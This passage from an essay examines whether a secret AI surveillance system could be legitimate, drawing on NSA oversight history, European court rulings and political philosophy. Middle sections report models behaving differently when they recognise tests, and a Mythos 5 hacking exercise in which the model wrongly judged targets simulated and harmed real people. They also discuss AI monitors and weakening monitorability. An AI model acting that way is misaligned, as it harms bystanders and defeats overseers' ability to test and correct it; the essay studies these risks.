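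One result was a 1978 law that created a secret court to approve intelligence surveillance inside the United States. That court later supervised the collection of Americans' phone records, which is a test of whether oversight can work in secret.

### Phone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The secret court took over supervision in 2006 and heard only the government's side.

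The court did correct some abuses. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records daily against an alert list of about 17,800 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the required standard of suspicion. The judge restricted the agency's access for several months. This is fair evidence that a private forum can make a secret programme obey its rules. But the correction took nearly three years to come, and the judge depended on the government to report the violations.

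Some members of Congress also knew about the programme. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what that interpretation was. He could question officials, but he had little chance of imposing consequences when most voters and many of his colleagues did not know what the argument was about.

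Snowden's leak in June 2013 made the NSA's bulk collection of phone records public. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme with access to classified evidence and reported in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had told the public that NSA surveillance had helped to stop more than 50 plots, though this figure covered other programmes too. Three of the board's five members concluded that the phone-records programme was unlawful, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

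The board's finding shows that a secret programme can run for over a decade before anybody independent checks whether it achieves its purpose. The public had to know that the programme existed for this check to happen, but did not need to see the classified files. The finding does not show that mass surveillance never works, since a list of phone calls contains far less than a freedom tag would record, and terrorists are rare enough for a useful system to go years without a success.

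The leak also made it possible to challenge the programme in the ordinary courts. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people suing could not show that anyone had monitored them. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could cite an order requiring its own phone company to hand over records. A federal appeals court accepted the case and ruled against the programme in 2015.

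### What European judges allow

The European Court of Human Rights has let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that they were watched. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a surveillance law without knowing whether it had ever been used on them. The court heard their complaint because the law's existence was itself a threat to everyone it might cover.

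The lawyers lost. The judges held that a democracy may sometimes monitor people secretly, but warned that such laws could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it". They accepted the German law because it set conditions for surveillance and required a minister to report to a parliamentary board and to an independent commission that could overrule him. Officials also had to tell people afterwards that they had been monitored, once telling them would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

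*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception of messages, another practice Snowden had revealed. The court again declined to ban the practice but required "end-to-end safeguards", including independent approval at the start, checks at each later stage on whether the surveillance was necessary, and independent review afterwards. The British system failed partly because a minister approved the warrants and officials could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation.

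Both judgments allow a state to hide whom it is watching, as long as it publishes the law that permits this and gives independent people the power to supervise. A hidden watcher run by a state would fail the first condition, leaving anyone in the German lawyers' position with no published law to challenge. If a private group ran the watcher, nobody could even tell which state to sue.

All these cases involved people with careers to protect and superiors to please. An AI might have no such motives and could keep to its limits for a century. The record also leaves out any secret programmes that stayed secret, including any that were never abused, so we can't use it to tell how often hidden power leads to abuse. But outsiders corrected these programmes only after somebody told them there was something to correct.

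### A watcher that needs no correction

A defender of the hidden watcher could reply that accountability remedies human failings, which a reliably good AI would not have. Supervising it would then add little except the risk of a leak. Developers can also test an AI much more thoroughly than anyone can test a police chief, because they can copy it, put it through a million staged emergencies and read some of its reasoning.

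A good AI could still get facts wrong, such as which chemicals suggest bomb-making. Bovens's third reason for accountability is that it helps governments learn, which applies to well-meaning officials as much as to corrupt ones.

It would also be very hard to show in advance that the AI was good. Current models are far from meeting this standard. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

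Tests can establish an AI's character only if it behaves the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Recent models often recognise tests, though recognising a test need not change how a model acts. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for choices shaped by awareness of being tested. It found them in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

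How much a clean test result shows depends heavily on that missing estimate. Suppose an AI passes all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the 43 per cent of tests in which awareness shaped a choice are worthless, that limit rises to about 0.5 per cent. If nine in ten are worthless, only 100 useful tests remain and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. A policing system that could tolerate only one miss in 79,000 would need much stronger evidence than any of these results.

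An AI's suspicion that it is in a test can also cause harm directly. In 2026 UK AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

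*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. A hacking exercise differs from police work, and later models may do better, but a watcher that wrongly decided a case was a drill might wreck an innocent person's life or let a real plot go ahead.

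### AI overseers

The people running a hidden watcher could have other AI systems check it. Developers already do this with ordinary AI agents. One AI reviews another's actions, and often its written reasoning, and can block an action before it does harm. Such an overseer could meet all three parts of Bovens's definition by receiving reports, asking questions and stopping the watcher, without any human outside the group knowing.

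This would be better than no check, and it might catch many simple mistakes. However, many of these monitoring techniques are new, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An overseer that reads a model's reasoning also has to notice when the reasoning is bad, as with the invalid justifications in the hacking incident.

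An overseer built by the same group would probably share some of the watcher's blind spots, much as the FBI's supervisors shared their agents' assumptions. Someone would still have to use the same imperfect tests to establish that the overseer was trustworthy.

To stay secret, either system would also have to deceive nearly everyone, for as long as it existed, about what it was and what it had done. Its developers would need to make it very good at deception and still be sure that it never deceived them. If it reported that it had stopped 23 plots the day before and harmed nobody, they would have few independent ways to check.

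### What outside scrutiny would add

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that built AGI to keep it secret for some months by default. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for determining whether it was trustworthy. A similarly tiny group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because each additional expert might leak the secret.

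Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the intended ones, while the people in charge believe it is fine. He distinguishes failures that leave an AI willing to be corrected from those that lead it to stop people noticing the problem. He argues that a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems.

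His prediction is a judgement, and he says he is not confident in it. But the conditions he describes would be worse with a hidden watcher, which would have perhaps ten insiders instead of a few dozen and would stay secret for decades instead of months. Those insiders would also have strong motives to believe their project was working, since they would have staked the safety of the world on it.

He proposes that companies tell the public what their latest systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking them safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models they use internally. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The hacking incident is a small example of the benefit, because an outside organization ran the tests and published what went wrong.

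Openness has drawbacks, and Kokotajlo once opposed it because he feared it would intensify the race to build AGI. He changed his mind partly because he came to think rivals would race anyway and foreign spies would learn the secrets even if the public did not. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would still keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) away from terrorists. The same small group would still make the final decisions, but many more people could criticise them.

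The makers of a hidden watcher could try to get some of this scrutiny without giving up their secret by releasing an ordinary version of the same AI, letting thousands of researchers look for faults in it, and using what the researchers found. This would probably uncover some real problems. But the researchers would be studying an AI that wrote software and answered questions, and they would not know to test how the hidden version behaved when it read people's messages, sabotaged suspects and lied about it.

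## Benevolent rule without consent

People need to be able to correct a watcher because it may make mistakes or serve the wrong people. But suppose a watcher never harmed anyone through error, never favoured its makers, and stopped every attempt to destroy a city. Some philosophers think people living under it would still have a complaint, because nobody had given it the right to police them.

### Power and the right to use it

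Bostrom leaves this question open, because his argument is about what a civilisation must be able to do. He writes that global governance, as he means it, need not be able to stabilise the world "using only fully legitimate means". In theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency would be enough for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis. He doesn't recommend this. He says that legitimate means may be attractive for other reasons, and that one possible drawback of a world government is that some people might see it as less legitimate.

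Somebody who accepts the hypothesis and wants the policing to be public therefore has to add premises from elsewhere. One way to complete the argument is:

1. In a vulnerable world, somebody must be able to police everyone.
2. Whoever polices everyone needs a right to do so, as well as the power and the skill.
3. Nobody can have that right unless the people they police can know about the policing and challenge it.
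4. The policing must therefore be public.

Only the first premise comes from Bostrom. The second and third belong to the theory of legitimacy, which is about what gives anyone the right to rule.

A defender of a hidden watcher could reject the second premise. A passer-by who knocks a detonator out of a bomber's hand doesn't need a mandate, because anyone may defend others from murder. If the watcher only did the same thing many times a day, it is unclear why it would need a right to rule.

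A benevolent watcher would also need consent because it would have to settle questions that knowledge alone can't answer. Bostrom mentions that frightened states might lock people up whenever there seemed to be more than a 1 per cent chance that they would try to destroy a city. Even if the watcher's estimates were exactly right, stopping people with a 1 per cent chance of attacking would mean stopping ninety-nine harmless people for each attacker. If it waited until the chance was 50 per cent, it would stop only one harmless person per attacker, but it would have much less time to act. The facts don't determine which threshold is right, because the choice depends on how much harmless people should bear for everyone's safety, and the watcher shouldn't decide that for eight billion people without their consent.

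### Knowing best

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority suits a benevolent watcher better than most. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A biologist already has good reason not to help a mass murderer, but she may not know which DNA sequences are dangerous. If an AI does know, she will do better to follow its rules. She need not understand its reasoning, but Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that she must still be able to judge its track record.

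An open watcher could meet Raz's standard by publishing rules that people would do well to follow, but a hidden watcher could not, however wise, because it would never tell anyone what to do. If it secretly ruined a plotter's bacteria, it would have power over him but no authority in Raz's sense. Stopping him might still be right, but for reasons outside Raz's theory. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. How much privacy to give up for safety could be one of them.

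In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that people who know best are therefore entitled to rule. A dietician may know what her brother should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are and what biases they have.

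An open watcher could answer Estlund by basing its right to act on a vote or a treaty, while a hidden watcher could base it only on skill. But Estlund's objection shows only that expertise is not enough for a right to rule. Stopping a plague is more like taking a drunk driver's keys than padlocking someone's fridge, because it protects other people. Most people would let a stranger take the driver's keys, but they would probably feel differently if he kept copies of everyone's keys in case they drank.

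### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought that the consent of states was not enough, because many governments do not represent their people, and that worldwide democracy was not feasible. Their standard combines several tests, which give different results for different watchers.

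| Test | Open watcher under a treaty | Open watcher imposed by one power | Hidden watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic states consent | Yes | Not at first | Nobody can ask them |
| It respects basic human rights | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| It does more good than feasible alternatives | Possibly | Yes, if a treaty would come too late | Only if no open watcher would do as well |
| It keeps to its declared aims and procedures | Outsiders can check | Outsiders can check if the power lets them | It has declared none |
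| Outsiders have what they need to criticise it | Yes, if well designed | Depends on the power | No |

Buchanan and Keohane treat human rights, comparative benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so a hidden watcher that saved billions of lives would still have something in its favour. But they give special weight to informed criticism, and want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. This is because people disagree about what a global institution should do, and the institution holds much of the evidence about its own performance. Even a perfect hidden watcher would fail on this criterion, because outsiders could not tell it from a bad one.

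The middle column has a historical precedent. In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the Royal Navy to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's agreement, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize them. Brazil then passed an effective ban, and a trade that had brought in tens of thousands of enslaved Africans a year almost disappeared within a few years. Few people today would say that Britain should have waited for Brazil's consent. This somewhat supports Bostrom's remark that imposition by one power could be enough. But Brazilian politicians knew who was seizing the ships and protested, and British politicians argued openly about whether to continue. They could not have done so if Britain had secretly sunk the ships and made the sinkings look like accidents.

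### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if they are subject to a power they cannot control, even if nobody ever uses it against them. He calls this condition domination. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow retells Pettit's example of a slave whose master could thwart all the slave's plans but is kind and lets him live as he likes. Most people would still say that the slave is not free. Domination does not require the master to do anything wrong, so a watcher who behaved perfectly would still dominate people who could not control it.

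On Pettit's view, people avoid domination by a government if they share control over it equally. An open watcher might come close to this if legislatures could narrow its powers and courts could overrule it. Pettit suggests that citizens who lose a political decision should be able to regard it as tough luck and not as a sign of someone's ill will. People who did not know about a hidden watcher would attribute all its interventions to luck, but only because somebody had deceived them. Pettit's test requires that people could still regard the outcome as tough luck if they knew the facts.

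Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, argues against Pettit that if the mere ability to interfere is domination, everyone is always dominated and no institution can change this. A large enough group of your neighbours could band together and overpower you, and although the police might stop them, the police could also join in. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny instead explains the slave's complaint as an objection to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

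This is a good reason not to count every imaginable coalition as a master. It is a weaker reason to exempt a watcher, which could read your messages immediately, without first having to agree on a plan with others as your neighbours would.

Kolodny's objection depends more than Pettit's on whether humans control the watcher. If ten insiders controlled it, Kolodny could say that they had secretly placed themselves above everyone else. If no human controlled it, his objection would be less clear, because being under a machine's power may not make anyone inferior to another person. Pettit's objection would still apply as long as the AI was an agent that could choose to interfere.

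### The God Machine

In a 2012 paper, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson tested the value of freedom with a thought experiment about an even more intrusive protector. Vagena (2018) translated the paper into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In their scenario, everybody by 2050 has genetically modified brain cells that transmit their activity and respond to light. A self-improving computer called the God Machine reads everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. It ignores minor lies and infidelity, but if a man intends to murder someone and would certainly do it, the machine makes him "change his mind". He never notices the change, and thinks he found the idea repugnant because of his moral education.

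People know that the God Machine exists, so it is not a hidden watcher. They suspect that it intervenes but don't know how often. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, assumes that they also know its purpose. Only its interventions are secret, even from the people whose minds it changes.

This knowledge gives people some choices. Those who want to remain completely free take extra moral training, so that the machine never has a reason to alter them. Others could connect to it voluntarily, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and Savulescu and Persson think this would respect their autonomy. Children might be connected at first and decide for themselves as adults. Nobody could make these choices about a hidden watcher. Young also notes that an intended victim who knew about the machine would have no reason to fear that he was about to die. With a hidden watcher,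 he would be just as safe but would be terrified because he didn't know it.

Savulescu and Persson accept that people connected against their will would lose some autonomy. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they reply that the absence of serious crime would outweigh this loss. The same review quotes David DeGrazia's similar view that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. But the bioethicist John Harris called the machine "horrific". He compared someone whose brain contained a mechanism for blocking wrong decisions to a man who isn't free to leave a room because the door is locked, even though he doesn't know it.

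Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, use Harris's own example to argue against him. If the man in the locked room wants to stay and never tries the handle, he stays freely, since the lock plays no part in his decision. Likewise, someone who never thinks of murder refrains from it freely, whether or not a machine would have stopped him. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied by asking whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it takes away the possibility of choosing to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu's argument still seems right about praise and blame. It would even favour a hidden watcher, since people unaware of it would not consider it when deciding how to act. But the argument doesn't establish who has the right to impose such constraints on others.

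Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates everyone, including people it never alters, because it could use the techniques that stop a murderer to control people's motives in general. He also contrasts adjusting someone's brain with teaching him. A teacher has to be ready to justify what she teaches, and her pupil might persuade her that she is wrong. A machine that adjusts his brain treats him as an object, even if the result is the same.

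This distinction also applies to the watchers. A freedom officer can at least talk to a wearer before anyone uses force. A hidden watcher that corrupts a plotter's files does not tamper with his mind, but it arranges his circumstances so that he gives up for false reasons.

When Harris compared life under the God Machine to slavery, Persson and Savulescu answered that it removes only a few options, much as laws do. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the machine interferes too often, but it misses Pettit's point, because the kind master hardly interferes at all. They do better when they imagine an elected assembly that regularly reviews which acts the machine prevents. However, some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would always be forbidden and others always permitted. If members were about to vote to change these rules, the machine would alter their decision.

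Many constitutions also prevent a majority from changing some principles. Germany's bars any amendment that abandons the protection of human dignity. But a German legislator whose amendment fails knows that it has failed and can go on arguing for it. In Persson and Savulescu's assembly, she would find that she no longer wanted to propose it. The machine would therefore control the assembly's members on the questions that matter most, even though they were supposed to be in charge of it.

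### When nobody can follow the reasons

Another reason an open watcher can be hard to control is that it may be much cleverer than its overseers. Rost examines an AI that far exceeds every human institution across a wide range of tasks but has a limited public mandate, such as monitoring existential risks. Human institutions can override it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, but it still has trouble meeting each of the six conditions he sets for acceptable rule.

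| Condition | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can't follow its reasons, so they can't judge whether to accept them | New political theory |
| Non-domination | People can't effectively contest decisions by something that outperforms them | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (keeping decisions as local as possible) | It can do almost any job better, so its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
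| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions, such as several AIs that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers can't evaluate its explanations for themselves | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress |

Rost classes the first four as structural failures, which would persist however anyone built the system. He traces them to the assumption, which political theorists have never had to state, that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see the inflation rate and replace the governor. If the AI is far more capable than its overseers, such checks tend to fail together, because each depends on someone being able to evaluate what the AI does.

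Rost considers the objection that he rigged the result by taking his conditions from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions. This only partly answers the objection, because he defines his AI as something people cannot properly evaluate, and it then fails conditions that require people to evaluate it. His distinction between problems that engineers or constitution-writers might solve and problems they can't is more useful.

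A policing AI might not be far beyond its overseers. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet see into, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. A freedom tag's software would mostly recognise objects and movements, and an inspector could check whether it was right by opening the suspect's cupboard. The AI's record would be harder to judge where there was nothing to inspect, because a century without a catastrophe could mean either that it had prevented many or that nobody had ever invented a black-ball technology.

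An open watcher could therefore fail some of Rost's conditions if it was clever enough. A hidden watcher would not be the kind of limited authority he analyses, because the public could not override or reauthorise it. People would need to know about such an AI to ask for the remedies in the last column, though openness would not guarantee that its rule was legitimate.

### Would people have agreed?

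A defender of secret global policing could argue that people would have agreed to it if anyone could have asked them, because nearly everyone would rather live than die in a man-made plague. Surgeons reason this way when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. They presume that she wants to live, and nobody thinks they wrong her.

Surgeons presume consent only when a patient can't give it, and they tell her afterward what they did. The public, however, can be asked. A surgeon who avoided asking a conscious patient because she might refuse could hardly claim to be acting on her consent. The insiders running a secret surveillance system would be closer to that surgeon, unless asking the public would itself cause the disaster.

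The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know it was valuable, and you found out on Tuesday. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. What people would have agreed to may be evidence of what is good for them or fair to them, but it does not bind them as a real promise does.

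Wanting to survive is different from wanting a particular protector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilisation's chance of surviving a century is 80 per cent with no watcher, 90 per cent with an open one and 91 per cent with a hidden one. The wish to survive is a strong reason to prefer either watcher to none, but secrecy adds only one percentage point. People could reasonably disagree about whether that point is worth being deceived for the rest of their lives. The argument for presuming their consent to a hidden watcher would be much stronger if an open one gave no protection.

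Estlund has a more demanding idea, normative consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger named Joe to help her with the injured, and he refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, because withholding his consent would be wrong. A state that refused to join the only system capable of preventing a pandemic might be in a similar position, which would help to justify imposing an open watcher on it. This reasoning covers a hidden watcher only if refusing one would also be wrong, and the comparison with Joe is weak for someone who would accept an open watcher and refuse only the secrecy.

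### Breaking the law and admitting it

Sometimes a ruler has no time to ask for consent before acting. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended what he called prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought that lawmakers could not foresee every emergency, and that people rarely object when a ruler plainly uses this power for their benefit.

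Locke also repeated a saying that bears directly on a benevolent watcher, that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. A good prince's subjects let him exceed the law because they trust him, and his successors then claim the same power as a right. For Locke, the people ultimately judge whether a ruler has abused this power, so they have to be able to see what he did.

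The legal scholar Oren Gross developed a modern version in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argues that in an extreme emergency, officials may break the law if they believe they must to protect the public. They then have to publicly disclose what they did and let the public decide how to respond. People can ratify it by re-electing the officials, pardoning them or passing a law that protects them, or they can prosecute, sue or remove them from office. Gross wants officials to be unsure how the public will respond, so that they break the law only when the need is great enough to risk their own future.

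Abraham Lincoln came close to benevolent rule without consent in 1861. After the American Civil War began, he enlarged the army without authority from Congress and allowed military officers to hold people without bringing them before a judge. In July he defended these acts in a message to Congress. Congress approved the military measures that August and in 1863 passed a law authorising him to suspend the right to a court hearing. Many people still think he went too far, and they can argue about it because he acted in public.

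Gross's model could cover a short period of secrecy. Suppose a laboratory discovers that anyone can make a deadly virus with an ordinary machine. Its staff and a few officials use an AI to watch the machines' owners secretly for three months while the manufacturers install a fix. They keep full records and do nothing that they can't undo or compensate for. Then they announce what they did, withhold only the recipe, and face the courts. Software researchers use a similar period of secrecy, without the surveillance, when they give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it.

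Making sure that the three months end is difficult. If only the insiders know the deadline, they can extend it, and each extension will seem reasonable to them. Ancient Rome handled this by publicly appointing a dictator for no more than six months. Rost describes how Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and immediately resigned. His fellow citizens knew he was supposed to step down, which put pressure on him to do so. Secret officials would need a substitute for this pressure, such as giving sealed records to several independent courts to open on a fixed date. The officials would have to accept the risk that a court would expose the secret early.

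Ratification also has to be a real choice. Rost warns that a highly capable AI that exceeds its mandate in a crisis will probably win approval afterwards, because its intervention worked. Grateful survivors may not ask whether a milder intervention would also have worked. And if nobody could switch the watcher off, telling people about it would not give them a chance to reject it.

Permanent concealment cannot meet Gross's conditions, because the disclosure never comes. Long concealment meets them less well the longer it lasts, because more people die before they can judge what officials did in their name. About 60 million people die in the world each year, so some 15 million would die during three months of secrecy. After fifty years, most of the adults who were alive at the start would be dead. If the danger lasted that long, officials could still announce the policing and keep only the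 recipe secret. This would not work if the danger could be stopped only by policing that nobody knew about. Keeping the policing secret might then save billions of people, but officials would still have no authority to do it under Gross's model.
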